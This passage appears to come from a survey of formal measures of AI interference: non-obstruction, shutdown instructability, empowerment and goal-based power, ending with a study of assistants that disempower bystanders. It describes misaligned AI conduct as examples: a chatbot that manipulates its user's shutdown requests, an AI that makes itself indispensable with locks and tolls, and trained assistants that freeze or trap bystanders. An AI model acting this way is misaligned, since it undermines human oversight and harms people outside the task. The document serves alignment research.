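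Turner also limits the period to something like a year, so that the comparison ends before some other powerful AI changes the world. The length of the limit can change the result, as it does for the freeze in the hub. With no discounting and a limit of ten steps, the affected agent can still enter any open room after its three frozen steps, so it loses nothing. With a limit of two steps, it can't enter any room, so the freeze obstructs four goals. Turner adds that the inequality should ideally hold at every later point in the game as well as when the AI is switched on. Even with a time limit, the comparison with "off" can give the wrong answer if people would have switched on a similar AI instead, or if they were doomed without the AI.

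### Extending the definition to two artificial agents

Turner wrote his definition for a human and an AI. It can be extended to two artificial agents if "on" means that the acting agent is present and "off" means that it is absent. The formula stays the same, since it only requires a policy for the acting agent and a plan for each goal of the affected agent. The extension may also make pol easier to find. Turner concedes that nobody can work out the plan a human would follow for every goal. With a trained robot, however, engineers can often give it one goal after another and watch what it does.

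The case for a broad S is weaker here. Turner wanted many goals in S because people are unsure of their own. A delivery robot has a reward function that somebody wrote. If S contains only that function, non-obstruction just means that the acting agent must not reduce the robot's expected return. A broader S makes sense if the robot's owner may give it another job tomorrow. But then the options that matter are the owner's, and one could measure the owner's attainable utility directly.

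### Optimal plans and real ones

The function pol brings the affected agent's abilities and beliefs into the definition. Suppose the acting agent in the hub locks nothing but hangs a "closed" sign on room 1. A perfect planner ignores the sign, so its attainable utility for room 1 is still 1, but an agent that believes the sign never tries the door, so its attainable utility is 0. The deception therefore counts as interference only if attainable utility is calculated from the plan the deceived agent would actually follow.

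Turner treats manipulation the same way. Suppose someone asks an AI for help buying shoes and ends up with a blue pair, whatever they would have preferred at the start. The AI has obstructed most of the preferences this person could have had. We can establish this without defining manipulation, which Turner thought much harder. It also follows that the same AI can be highly obstructive to ordinary people and almost harmless to someone clever enough to work around it.

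Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, studied unintended changes to what other agents know or believe. If someone changes your password, the right keystrokes would still open your account, but you no longer know them. To cover such cases, they adapted the expected-return reward from *Be Considerate*, writing the value of the state the robot leaves behind as V(h, s), where s is the true state and h is what the human has observed. The human acts based on these observations, but the results of those actions depend on the true state.

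In one of their simulated kitchens, the floor is wet. The human can't see the water but can see a "Wet Floor" sign, which falls over if the robot takes the shortest route. They trained one robot as if the human could see everything. It knocked the sign over, because a human who could see the water wouldn't need a sign. The simulated human then slipped, for a penalty of 10. A second robot, trained with the value function for a human who relies on the sign, walked around it and took a penalty of 2 itself.

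The size of a loss also depends on how the human responds to a false belief. In another kitchen, a robot that considers only its own task puts the dishes away in the wrong cupboard. A human who checks the other cupboard after finding the first one empty loses 7, but a human who looks in only one cupboard can never finish the task, even though the robot put the dishes in the same place.

A drawback of using the human's real behaviour is that the robot can learn to hide information that would lead the human to do worse, as it does in the last of these experiments. An open cupboard would reveal expired food. The human can't tell that it has expired and would eat it and get sick, so the robot closes the cupboard. The reward also ignores false beliefs that don't reduce the human's return, as Klassen and colleagues acknowledge. Non-obstruction has the same gap, because a lie that affects none of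 the goals in S doesn't count as obstruction.

### People who would have made a mistake anyway

Soon after Turner published the definition, a critic argued that it protects people's mistakes. As technology improves, people may become very good at achieving some narrow goal and mistakenly commit themselves to it. The critic's example was a utopia for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles. If people would build this world with the AI off, their attainable utility for the hairstyle goal is very high in the baseline. A non-obstructive AI must then keep it at least that high, even if lowering it slightly would bring large gains on every other goal in S. With the hairstyle goal listed first, the AI may change attainable utility by (+1, 0, 0, …, 0), but not by (−1, +10, +10, …, +10).

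The same rule can forbid useful advice. Suppose people don't yet know whether they want P or Q, and their current plan achieves 100 for Q and 40 for P. The AI knows another plan that achieves 99 for Q and 90 for P. If it told them, they would sensibly switch, and if their goal turned out to be Q, they would lose 1. An AI that has to satisfy the exact inequality must therefore keep quiet. The critic thought it might even have to take irreversible steps early, before people noticed their mistake and wanted to change course.

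Assuming that people plan well, so that pol(P) is always a good plan for P, keeps their mistakes out of the baseline, but the definition then guarantees nothing to people who plan less well. An AI could pass even if it arranged things so that a near-perfect planner gained and everyone else met with disaster. The critic considered a different baseline, in which people act without the AI but know everything it knows, which would remove the reason to hide information. The critic later doubted that this would work, because it credits people with knowledge they wouldn't have if the AI were off.

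Turner replied that non-obstruction is a conceptual frame for understanding why people want corrigible AI. He had never proposed that an AI should search for its best policy subject to this inequality, and he stressed that the necessary values would be hard to compute. He compared the frame to Kepler's laws, which describe how planets move but are not a method for travelling to the moon. He also doubted that people's abilities are as uneven as the critic supposed. Attainable utility for a goal is defined on the assumption that people are trying to achieve it, and he expected people who tried to find reasonable ways to pursue most goals. Both agreed that a small margin would handle the likely cases. With a margin of 2%, the AI is allowed to mention the better plan, since 99 is more than 98% of 100.

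The reply defends Turner's use of the definition well, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use non-obstruction as a training constraint or as a test of whether an agent has interfered. The example of the better plan is also a problem for the exact definition even as a description, because few people would call accurate advice interference.

### Obeying a request to shut down

Neither non-obstruction nor corrigibility guarantees the other. An AI that hides where nobody can reach it, and replaces the little energy it uses, is non-obstructive even though nobody can correct it. An AI that accepts every correction may still obstruct people by acting too fast for anyone to correct it in time. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, worked out the exact relation for a simplified case where the only possible instruction is to shut down.

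In their model the AI makes a first decision, which may influence the human. The human then either requests shutdown or doesn't, and the AI makes a second decision, which may or may not lead to shutdown. Three properties matter:

- *Obedience*: if the human requests shutdown, the AI shuts down with probability 1. This has to hold even in situations where the human would not in fact make the request.
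- *Vigilance*: the human requests shutdown whenever letting the AI continue has a lower expected utility than shutdown, given what the human knows.
- *Caution*: if the AI shuts down, the human's expected utility is at least 0, where 0 stands for a neutral level.

A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that such a policy gives the human an expected utility of at least 0.

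Their version of non-obstruction uses a different baseline from Turner's. They vary the human's utility function and let the human's behavior change with it, and this behavior plays the role of pol. For each variation, the human must do at least as well in expectation as if the AI had shut down after its first decision. They consider only variations under which a vigilant human remains vigilant. They prove that a policy is non-obstructive for all such variations if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

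In one half of the proof, a vigilant human requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, and an obedient AI complies, so on average the human does at least as well as under shutdown. For the other half, if the AI would sometimes ignore a request, one can construct a human who makes the request in just that situation and suffers an enormous loss when it is ignored, which makes the AI worse than shutdown for that human. A similar construction covers lapses in vigilance. The proof therefore relies on a very large set of goals, including those of people who care about obedience above almost everything else. With a short list of goals, an AI could ignore some requests and still be non-obstructive.

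Carey and Everitt also show that shutting down at the right times isn't enough. In their example, a chatbot's user is equally likely to value or dislike the conversation. The chatbot manipulates the user into requesting the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they request. It therefore shuts down exactly when it should, and the user does as well on average as with an honest, obedient chatbot. But if the user's values change and the user simply wants to be obeyed, the user's expected utility is −1, compared with 0 if the chatbot shuts down.

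The theorem does not require the AI to be cautious, so an AI can be non-obstructive in this sense by making itself indispensable. Suppose an AI in the hub fits the four open rooms with locks that only it can operate, then charges a toll worth half the value of entering. The attainable utility for each of the four goals is 0.5 while the AI runs and 0 if it shuts down, so the affected agent has no reason to request shutdown, even if the AI would obey. The AI has therefore made no goal harder to reach compared with shutdown, but under Turner's baseline, in which it was never switched on, attainable utility for all four goals has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

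The theorem's conditions are hard to meet in practice. The human must be vigilant with probability 1, and whether they are vigilant depends on their true utility function. Carey and Everitt note that a designer who knew that function could build an AI to maximize it and would have much less need for instructions. They suggest that methods such as training an AI to explain the consequences of its plans might help people stay vigilant, but leave open how close to full vigilance such methods can bring them.

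The theorem also assumes that the affected party is entitled to give the acting agent orders. Two delivery robots from different companies have no such authority over each other, and it would be odd if non-interference required each to shut down whenever the other asked. For them, it makes more sense to use a limited list of delivery goals and compare each robot's attainable utility with what it would be if the other robot were absent.

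## Counting another agent's options: empowerment, choice and goal-based power

Whoever applies non-obstruction has to write a list of goals. Empowerment requires no such list, because it measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next, whatever the agent might want. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a drive for an agent's own behaviour, which would lead an agent with no particular task to the places where it had the most influence. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the appeal with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open. The affected agent's empowerment can serve as the quantity in the template for interference.

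### From entropy to channel capacity

Empowerment comes from information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of an outcome X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a draw among four equally likely rooms has 2 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. If A is an agent's action and S′ is the state that follows, the conditional entropy H(S′|A) is the average uncertainty about S′ that remains once we know A. The difference is the *mutual information*:

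I(S′; A) = H(S′) − H(S′|A)

Mutual information measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result. Suppose the affected agent is in the hub and picks uniformly at random among its six actions. Staying and trying the locked door both leave it in the hub, so it ends up there with probability 1/3 and in each of the four open rooms with probability 1/6. The entropy of the result is therefore 2.25 bits. Each action has only one possible result, so H(S′|A) is 0 and the mutual information is also 2.25 bits.

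The number depends on how often the agent picks each action. *Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information that any set of action probabilities can produce. Engineers use it for the maximum rate at which a noisy line can carry messages reliably. Empowerment treats the agent's actions as the message sent and its later observations as the message received:

empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(S′; A), starting from state s

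In the hub, the maximum is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, reached when all five end states (the hub and the four open rooms) are equally likely. Salge and colleagues show that in any deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. The probabilities p(a) describe what the agent could do, and it may never behave that way.

In a noisy world, empowerment depends on how much control an agent has over where it ends up, as well as on how many places it can reach. Suppose the acting agent installs a revolving floor behind the doors, so that every open door leads to one of the four rooms at random. The affected agent can still end up in all five places, but it can only choose whether to stay or go, so its empowerment falls to 1 bit. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm is the standard way to find the maximizing probabilities in such cases. It repeatedly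 shifts probability toward the actions whose results differ most from the average result.

For a longer horizon, n-step empowerment treats a sequence of n actions as a single message and the state after the last action as the signal received. Most published calculations fix the sequence in advance, so they understate the abilities of an agent that would adjust its actions to what it observes along the way.

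### The hub in bits

If the acting agent locks room 1, four end states remain and the affected agent's empowerment drops from 2.32 to 2 bits. Because empowerment is logarithmic, each further locked door reduces it by more than the one before. Locking the second room removes 0.42 bits, the third room 0.58 bits and the last room 1 bit. This is a reasonable property for a measure of interference, since losing one's only way out is worse than losing one of twenty.

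If the acting agent locks room 1 and opens room 5, five end states remain and empowerment is still 2.32 bits, even if somebody needs room 1 and nobody wants room 5. An average over equally weighted goals has the same fault, but one can put more weight on room 1, which empowerment doesn't allow.

As with non-obstruction, the loss from the freeze depends on the period considered. The loss is the full 2.32 bits over three steps or fewer, and zero over four steps.

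Counting states also requires deciding which states to treat as different. Suppose the acting agent locks every room but leaves a dial in the hub that the affected agent can turn to any of eight settings in one step. The affected agent can now reach eight distinguishable states, so its empowerment is 3 bits, more than it had with four open rooms. Any controllable but irrelevant feature can hide a loss of options in this way.

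The usual remedy is to restrict which observations count. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, simulated agents that dig and build in a world of blocks, and counted only the locations an agent could reach. Under that restriction, the dial's settings add nothing to the count. But someone must first judge that location matters and dial settings don't, and measuring options without a list of goals was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

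The observations can also be limited to what the affected agent perceives. If it wears a blindfold and can't tell one room from another, the four rooms count as one end state, and it has 1 bit left. Empowerment also depends on whether the agent knows its starting point. In an example by Salge and colleagues, an agent on an endless grid can move in four directions. It has 2 bits of empowerment if it knows its position, but none if it has no idea where it is, because it then can't predict what it will observe after any move. A measure that includes perception therefore counts blindfolding or disorienting someone as interference, even when every door stays open.

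### Effective empowerment

Empowerment assumes the agent could use any of its actions. *Effective empowerment* is the same mutual information calculated with the agent's actual action probabilities instead of the ones that maximize it. It excludes options the agent would never take, which can be an advantage or a serious flaw.

Suppose an affected agent wants room 1 with probability 0.6 and each of the other four rooms with probability 0.1, and always tries the door of the room it wants. With room 5 locked, its effective empowerment is 1.77 bits. If the acting agent locks room 1 and the affected agent keeps trying its door, effective empowerment falls to 1.36 bits. If the acting agent also unlocks room 5, it returns to 1.77 bits, although the affected agent is now stuck in the hub 60% of the time. This happens because entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on whether the 0.6 belongs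 to the room the agent wanted or to the hub where it is stuck.

A more determined agent, which always goes to room 1, has an effective empowerment of 0 bits because its behaviour is fully predictable. Locking the room leaves this at 0. If the agent then gives up and wanders at random among the four remaining end states, its effective empowerment rises to 2 bits, even though it has lost the only thing it wanted.

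### Estimating choice from what an agent does

Effective empowerment is attractive mainly because an observer can estimate something close to it. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted an agent that helps another (the leader) without knowing the leader's goals. They proposed that it should maximize the leader's *choice*, and defined three versions:

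- discrete choice is the number of states the leader might be in after n steps, given its policy;
- entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps;
- immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

Entropic choice is related to empowerment through the definition of mutual information. When the leader's own policy supplies the action probabilities, I(S′; A) is the entropic choice minus H(S′|A). In a deterministic world H(S′|A) is 0, so entropic choice equals effective empowerment. Entropic choice can't exceed the logarithm of discrete choice, because entropy is highest when all the possible states are equally likely.

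The second term matters in a noisy world. A leader that always steps onto the revolving floor has 2 bits of entropic choice, because it may land in any of four rooms, but no effective empowerment, because its actions don't affect which one. A crowd that jostles the leader would raise its entropic choice in the same way. Franzmeyer and colleagues condition on the helper's actions, which removes the variation the helper causes but leaves any caused by third parties. In their calculations, they assume the helper stands still for the next n steps.

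Immediate choice takes the least computation of the three measures, but it assumes that different actions lead to different states. This assumption fails in the hub, where trying a locked door has the same result as staying. If the acting agent locks room 1 and the leader keeps trying the handle, the leader's action probabilities do not change, so its immediate choice does not fall.

The first experiments used small grids in which the leader had learned to fetch an apple and the helper tried to maximize the leader's options. In one, a door stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch, and helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to stand there. In another, the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, and the helper only had to keep out of the way. A helper with a short horizon and a high discount factor stood in the entrance and kept the leader from the apple, because the leader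 would have had few choices inside the corridor.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested Assistance via Empowerment, an earlier method by Yuqing Du and others (2020) that estimates the leader's empowerment with a simulator. They tried every horizon from 1 to 12. The helper opened the door at horizons 2 to 5 and kept the corridor clear at horizons 1 and 2, so only horizon 2 passed both tests. They suspect the other horizons failed because the approximation used in practice mixes in the helper's own empowerment.

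The experiments in larger games used immediate choice. In a foraging game, two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. With a cooperative partner, the leader had 55.3% of the maximum immediate choice and 94.3% of the normalized reward. With a partner that moved at random, it had 19.1% and 4.0%. In a game of tag, where pursuers chase the leader, its immediate choice was 56.7% in the high-reward condition and 26.9% in the low-reward one. Helpers trained to raise the leader's choice did about as well in foraging as a helper that received the leader's own reward. They did better in tag, probably because choice gives feedback at every step, while the leader is rarely caught.

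A third test had no spatial layout. The helper handed out three kinds of resource to two consumers, each of which wanted only two of them. When the helper assigned resources at random, 33.6% of attempts to consume one failed. The failure rate was 8.1% for a helper trained on the consumers' rewards and between 7.1% and 8.2% for helpers trained on choice. The standard deviations are around 18 percentage points, so these differences are too small to rank the trained helpers.

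These results support using choice as a stand-in for reward when the leader's success depends on having room to move. They are weaker evidence that the helper can rely on observation alone, because in foraging and tag its reward was computed directly from the leader's policy. Only the small-grid experiments tested estimates built from observed transitions.

It is also doubtful that more entropy in an agent's behaviour is a good sign. Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two players who must both reach a target. Player 1 can step on a key that opens a lock beside player 2. If this clears player 2's route to the target, player 2 has more options but becomes more certain which way to go, so the entropy of its next action falls. If the key opens other locks instead,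 player 2 gets additional moves that don't help. They therefore give player 1 credit for reducing player 2's uncertainty, whereas maximizing immediate choice would reward increasing it. The example shows that a single number for the spread of an agent's behaviour can't distinguish an agent that has lost its options from one that has found a good option.

### Power as a count of attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, put goals back in, but a very wide range of them. A goal is a set of states in which the person counts as having attained it, and every state must belong to at least one goal. For each goal g they define the person's capability C as 1 in any state that belongs to g, 0 in a final state that doesn't, and otherwise

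C(s) = γ · E[C(s′)]

so C is the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. The expectation uses a model of how the person would behave if g were their goal, together with the expected behaviour of the robot and of everyone else. Individual power is then

power(s) = log₂ Σ C(s)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals and ζ is a number above 1. A person who can attain any of k goals immediately and for certain has log₂ k bits, the same as deterministic empowerment.

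Both formulas have some justification, although the second is better supported than the first. Six axioms about capability imply that C depends on an expected value of some transformation of next-step capability. One of these axioms is that capability is zero only if the person can't reach the goal at all. The axioms don't determine the transformation, and Heitzig and Potham say they picked the simplest one.

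For power there are seven axioms, and they fix the formula almost completely:

1. Power depends only on how capabilities are distributed, and not on which goal has which capability.
2. It varies continuously and rises whenever any capability rises.
3. If two situations agree on one goal, that goal doesn't affect which situation gives more power.
4. Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing.
5. Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
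6. Delaying everything equally doesn't change the order of situations.
7. If a situation consists of two unrelated parts, the powers in the parts add up.

The first four conditions imply that power is some function of a sum over goals, with one term for each goal. The fifth makes each term curve upward, so that reaching one goal with certainty counts for more than having a probability of 1/2 of reaching each of two goals. The sixth makes that curve a power function with an exponent above 1. The seventh makes the function applied to the sum a logarithm, because k options in one part and m in the other make k × m combinations, and a logarithm turns that product into a sum.

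They leave the exponent ζ open but suggest 2 for symmetry. Suppose there are k possible outcomes, each counted as a goal. Someone who can bring about any of them has log₂ k bits of power, and someone who faces one fixed outcome has 0. If all k are equally likely whatever the person does, power is (1 − ζ) · log₂ k. With ζ = 2 this is −log₂ k, as far below zero as full control is above it.

Applying this to the hub requires six goals, five for entering each of the rooms and one for being in the hub, which the affected agent has already attained. An open room is one step away, so a competent agent's capability for it is γ before the freeze and γ⁴ after it. The table compares the results in bits for ζ = 2 and two discount factors.

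| Action | Empowerment, 1 step | Empowerment, 4 steps | Power, γ = 0.9 | Power, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.08 | 2.30 |
| Lock room 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.78 | 1.98 |
| Lock room 1, open room 5 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.08 | 2.30 |
| Freeze for three steps | 0 | 2.32 | 1.44 | 2.23 |

Discounting removes the sudden jump between horizons of three and four steps. But the discount factor still determines whether a short freeze counts as worse than a permanently locked door, and the ranking is reversed between the two columns.

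Exchanging room 1 for room 5 again shows no loss, because the first axiom requires that result. Any measure that treats goals neutrally counts a new option as full compensation for an old one, however many goals it covers. Non-obstruction avoids this because it makes the comparison separately for each goal.

The fifth axiom also conflicts with non-obstruction. Suppose rooms 1 and 2 are each open half the time, and the acting agent makes room 1 always open and room 2 always locked. Ignoring discounting, the two rooms contributed 0.25 + 0.25 to the sum before the change and contribute 1 + 0 after it. The affected agent's power has increased, even though someone who wanted room 2 can no longer get in.

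An important advantage of individual power over effective empowerment is that it depends on how the person would behave under each goal, so the goal they have today makes no difference. An affected agent that always goes to room 1 still loses power when the acting agent locks room 3. The behaviour model also accounts for false beliefs. If an agent believes the "closed" sign on room 1, its capability for reaching that room falls to 0, but its empowerment is unchanged because trying the door would still work.

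### Power, empowerment and too many options

One of the paper's propositions compares power with channel capacity in the simplest setting, where a fully rational person acts once and each possible outcome is a goal. With ζ = 1, power is at least as large as empowerment. With a larger exponent, it is at least as large as a version of empowerment that subtracts (ζ − 1) · H(S′|A), a penalty for unpredictable results. In the revolving floor example, the affected agent can stay in the hub for certain or reach each of the four rooms with probability 1/4. With ζ = 1, its power is log₂(1 + 4 × 1/4) = 1 bit, equal to its empowerment. With ζ = 2, its power falls to log₂(1 + 4 × 1/16) = 0.32 bits, because the larger exponent gives unreliable options less weight.

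The relation breaks down when people make mistakes, which power takes into account and empowerment doesn't. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who is *Boltzmann-rational*, choosing better options more often but not always. If the option they want is worth 1 and the others 0, they pick it out of k with probability

C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Adding options then has two effects, since there are more goals to attain but each is harder to pick out. Power is highest at about k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

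With β = 2 and ζ = 2, power is highest at about six options. Six options give 1.09 bits of power and twenty give only 0.65, whereas empowerment rises from 2.58 to 4.32 bits. A robot that maximized empowerment would offer as many options as possible, while one that maximized power would stop at six. Stopping at six makes sense as advice on designing a menu, but the measure is alarming as a definition of non-interference, because an acting agent that locked fourteen of twenty open rooms would increase the affected agent's power.

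The set of goals can also distort the result. If it contains ten variations on entering room 2 and only one on entering room 1, room 2 is counted ten times. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this and offer an alternative in which each state of the world model is its own goal. This removes the need to list goals, but the weights then depend on how detailed the world model is, so the dial with eight settings is a problem again. The paper analyses small cases by proof, without testing any of this in experiments, and then combines power across people and over time into an objective for a robot.

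### Several agents on one channel

So far, other agents have counted only as part of the environment. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) calculate empowerment for many agents that affect each other at the same time. They use the interference channel, a telecommunications model in which several senders each transmit to their own receiver and interfere with one another's signals. They treat each agent's actions as a signal to its own future state, and all other agents' actions as noise.

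To make this calculable, they approximate the effect of actions as linear and the randomness as Gaussian, and they give each agent a limited power budget P for its actions. With two agents and one controllable quantity, such as an angle, the first agent's empowerment reduces to

½ · log₂(1 + g²P / (σ² + h²Q))

where g is the strength of its own influence on the angle, σ² is the noise in its observations, h is the strength of the other agent's influence and Q is the other's budget. If g²P = 15 and σ² = 1, the first agent alone has 2 bits. A neighbour with h²Q = 4 reduces this to 1 bit. With more dimensions, each agent also has to decide how to spread its budget over different directions. The algorithm adjusts one agent's spread after another until none can gain by changing its own, which is a Nash equilibrium.

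The neighbour's term represents what the neighbour could do within its budget, so a strong neighbour reduces the first agent's empowerment even if it never moves. This may be right for a bully, but a reliable helper would also reduce the first agent's empowerment, because the model treats the helper's predictable actions as noise.

In Shah and colleagues' work, an *egoistic* agent picks the action that leads to the highest empowerment for itself, and an *altruistic* one picks the action that leads to the highest empowerment for another, named agent. When choosing, both kinds of agent assume that all other agents' current actions are zero, even though Shah and colleagues treat other agents as a source of noise when calculating an agent's empowerment.

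This can underestimate the loss when agents' effects combine. Suppose two acting agents in the hub each consider locking a different room. Each calculates that the affected agent would lose 0.32 bits if the other acting agent did nothing. If both lock their rooms, three end states remain and the loss is 0.74 bits, more than the sum of the two estimates.

The first experiment joined two pendulums at their tips with an elastic tendon. Each agent could apply torque at its own hinge, and its empowerment measured control over its own angle. When both agents were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger one tended to swing upright and stay there, holding the weaker one down through the tendon, although neither set out to restrain the other. When their strengths were similar, both could end up upright. When the right-hand agent was altruistic, the left-hand one reached the upright position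 over a much wider range of strengths, including some at which it could not have done so for itself.

The second experiment used a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn the way their neighbours are heading. Without further control, they soon all flew in the same direction, and their average empowerment over their own headings fell steadily. Egoistic agents kept their empowerment much higher by splitting into two streams that moved in opposite directions. A variant with 100 agents showed that maximizing one agent's options can reduce those of a whole group. In it, 99 agents were altruistic toward a single leader. The leader flew against the rest and its empowerment rose, while the others lined up with each other and gave up their own freedom of direction.

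In an earlier flocking model by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, each agent had a closely related aim, to keep as many different future views as possible, and the flock stayed together and aligned. The two models also differ in method, but Shah and colleagues conclude that it matters what an agent observes about its reachable futures. An aligned flock would count as a loss under a measure of interference based on headings, but might not under one based on views.

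### What an estimate requires

The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. An agent in a maze with five actions per step has 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost ten million of ten. Salge and colleagues reduce the computation in deterministic worlds by trying a random sample of sequences and counting the different end states. If a random sequence reaches a state with probability p, a sample of m sequences finds that state with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. In one of their test cases, nine of the ten end states have a probability of 1% each, and a hundred samples find about 6.7 of the ten on average. States that need a precise series of moves are the most likely to be missed, so an acting agent could cut off the one complicated route to an important state without changing the estimate.

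The computation required by the interference-channel method also grows with the square of the number of agents, since each may disturb every other. In the flock, influence between distant agents was negligible, so the calculation could be limited to neighbours. Agents that share a market or a computer network may have no such neighbourhoods. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power requires calculating a capability for every goal, and they leave methods for large worlds to later work.

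Empowerment also requires the affected agent's action set and a model of what each action would do. Franzmeyer and colleagues consider the need for a simulator the main drawback of empowerment. Recorded behaviour alone can mislead, because a correlation between actions and later states may have a common cause. If a delivery robot always sets off when a gate opens, we can't tell from the record whether the robot could have opened the gate. The manufacturer of an artificial agent may be able to supply its action set, but nobody can supply a person's.

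Measures based on observed states avoid this requirement, but they cover only what the affected agent has done while observed. An emergency exit that nobody has ever used would not appear in the record, so locking it would not change the estimate.

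## Measuring how an assistant disempowers a bystander

Researchers can calculate an agent's empowerment directly in a simulated world, because they can list the agent's actions and work out what each would do. Yang and colleagues built such worlds to study an assistant that serves one person (the user) while another person (the bystander) has their own task nearby. The assistant is the acting agent and the bystander is the affected agent. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had caregiving in mind in an earlier conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*. A care robot that doesn't know what its patient wants may try to give the patient more options, but family members and other carers use the same rooms.

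### The definition

Let E_B(s) be the bystander's empowerment in state s. Yang and colleagues add it up along the whole course of events, with discounting, and compare two assistants:

disempowerment = E[Σ γᵗ · E_B(sₜ)] under a reference assistant − E[Σ γᵗ · E_B(sₜ)] under the trained assistant

The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if the result is above zero. The reference assistant picks its actions uniformly at random. The formula sums over time, so a long loss counts for more than a short one of the same depth.

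Their program estimates E_B by simulation. For each action the bystander could take next, it simulates that action, lets everyone move at random until three steps have passed, and records only where the bystander ends up. The estimate is the mutual information between the first action and the final position when all first actions are equally likely. It is therefore effective empowerment with random behaviour in place of the bystander's own, rather than empowerment as channel capacity.

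This estimate gives much lower numbers than channel capacity. Suppose an agent on an endless open grid can stay put or move in four directions. After three steps it can be in any of 25 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits. The estimate is only 0.71 bits, because the two moves after the first are random and obscure its effect. The estimate falls to 0.30 bits in a corridor one cell wide, and to 0 for an agent shut in a single cell.

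Training used a discount factor of 0.99 and episodes of 50 steps. With these values, the definition gives a total of about 28 bits for an agent that spends the whole episode on the open grid. Freezing the agent for the first three steps removes about 2.1 bits, while shutting it in a cell from the start removes all 28.

### When local tradeoffs add up to disempowerment

In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, Yang and colleagues left a formal account of when disempowerment occurs to future work. A revised version supplies a theorem. It concerns tradeoff actions, which raise the user's empowerment by at least some amount δ_U and lower the bystander's by at least δ_B. If H(s) is the set of such actions in state s, the theorem uses the quantity

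η = Σ d(s) · max(π(H(s)) − π_ref(H(s)), 0)

where the sum runs over all states, π(H(s)) is the probability that the trained assistant picks a tradeoff action in s, and π_ref(H(s)) is the same probability for the reference assistant. The weight d(s) is the discounted number of times the trained assistant visits s. So η measures how much more often the trained assistant makes tradeoffs than the reference assistant would in the same places. States where it makes fewer count as zero and don't offset the others.

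According to the theorem, disempowerment arises when an assistant systematically picks actions that help the user at the bystander's expense. Suppose a tradeoff action reduces the bystander's empowerment by 0.4 bits, and the assistant chooses whether to take it only once, at the start. If the assistant takes it with probability 0.9 and the reference assistant does so with probability 0.2, then η is 0.7 and the extra tradeoffs reduce the bystander's empowerment by 0.28 bits on average.

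That loss leads to disempowerment overall only if the bystander doesn't recover it. For example, an assistant that steps into a corridor to clear a box blocks the bystander for a moment but leaves the corridor easier to use. Showing that local losses produce an overall loss therefore requires a bound on what the bystander gains later or from the assistant's other actions.

The theorem does little more than add up known effects, since calculating η requires knowing the assistant's policy and what its actions do. A designer can't use it to predict which buildings or tasks will cause trouble. The user's gain, δ_U, doesn't affect the bystander's loss, because an action that helped nobody would disempower the bystander just as much. The gain matters because it explains why training would lead an assistant to choose such actions.

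### The test grids

The Disempower-Grid test suite consists of 5 × 5 grid worlds with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. All three agents choose their actions at the same time. The user and the bystander each get a reward for reaching their own goal. Neither reward depends on the other, so the rewards don't make them rivals.

Yang and colleagues varied the assistant's abilities over four levels. At the lower levels it has a body that takes up a cell, and it can move only the boxes next to it. At the higher levels it has no body and can move any box in the grid, and at the highest it can also freeze the bystander for three steps. They trained each assistant on one of two objectives. The empowerment-maximizing assistant tries to raise the user's empowerment and doesn't know either person's goal. The goal-inferring assistant tries to get the user to the goal. It observes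 that goal directly, so it represents an assistant that has already correctly inferred what its user wants.

Each combination of level and objective had 100 layouts, which a program generated at random under some constraints. The program places the user in a spot with few ways out and puts boxes around it, so the assistant has something useful to do. It then puts the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path and discards layouts in which the bystander can't reach the goal. The bystander therefore tends to start with a clear route that it could lose.

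### What the assistants did

Across the eight combinations, the assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of layouts. Both extremes come from the level with freezing, where the empowerment-maximizing assistant had the lowest rate and the goal-inferring assistant had the highest. With 100 layouts each, chance can't explain a gap this large.

An assistant that knows what its user wants can still gain from freezing a bystander wherever their routes cross, because a bystander in the way delays the user. The empowerment-maximizing assistant has a weaker reason to do this. The user's empowerment is estimated over only the next three steps, with the bystander assumed to move at random, so a bystander on the other side of the grid hardly affects it. The reference assistant probably contributes to the gap too, because at this level it also freezes the bystander from time to time. If it had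 twenty actions to choose from and each new freeze restarted the three steps, it would hold the bystander still about 14% of the time, and an assistant that did so slightly less often could appear harmless by comparison.

Assistants disempowered the bystander in four ways:

- An assistant with a body sat on the bystander's goal.
- An assistant moved a box into a narrow passage and created a bottleneck.
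- An assistant left the bystander trapped behind a box it could have moved (disempowerment by omission).
- An assistant froze the bystander.

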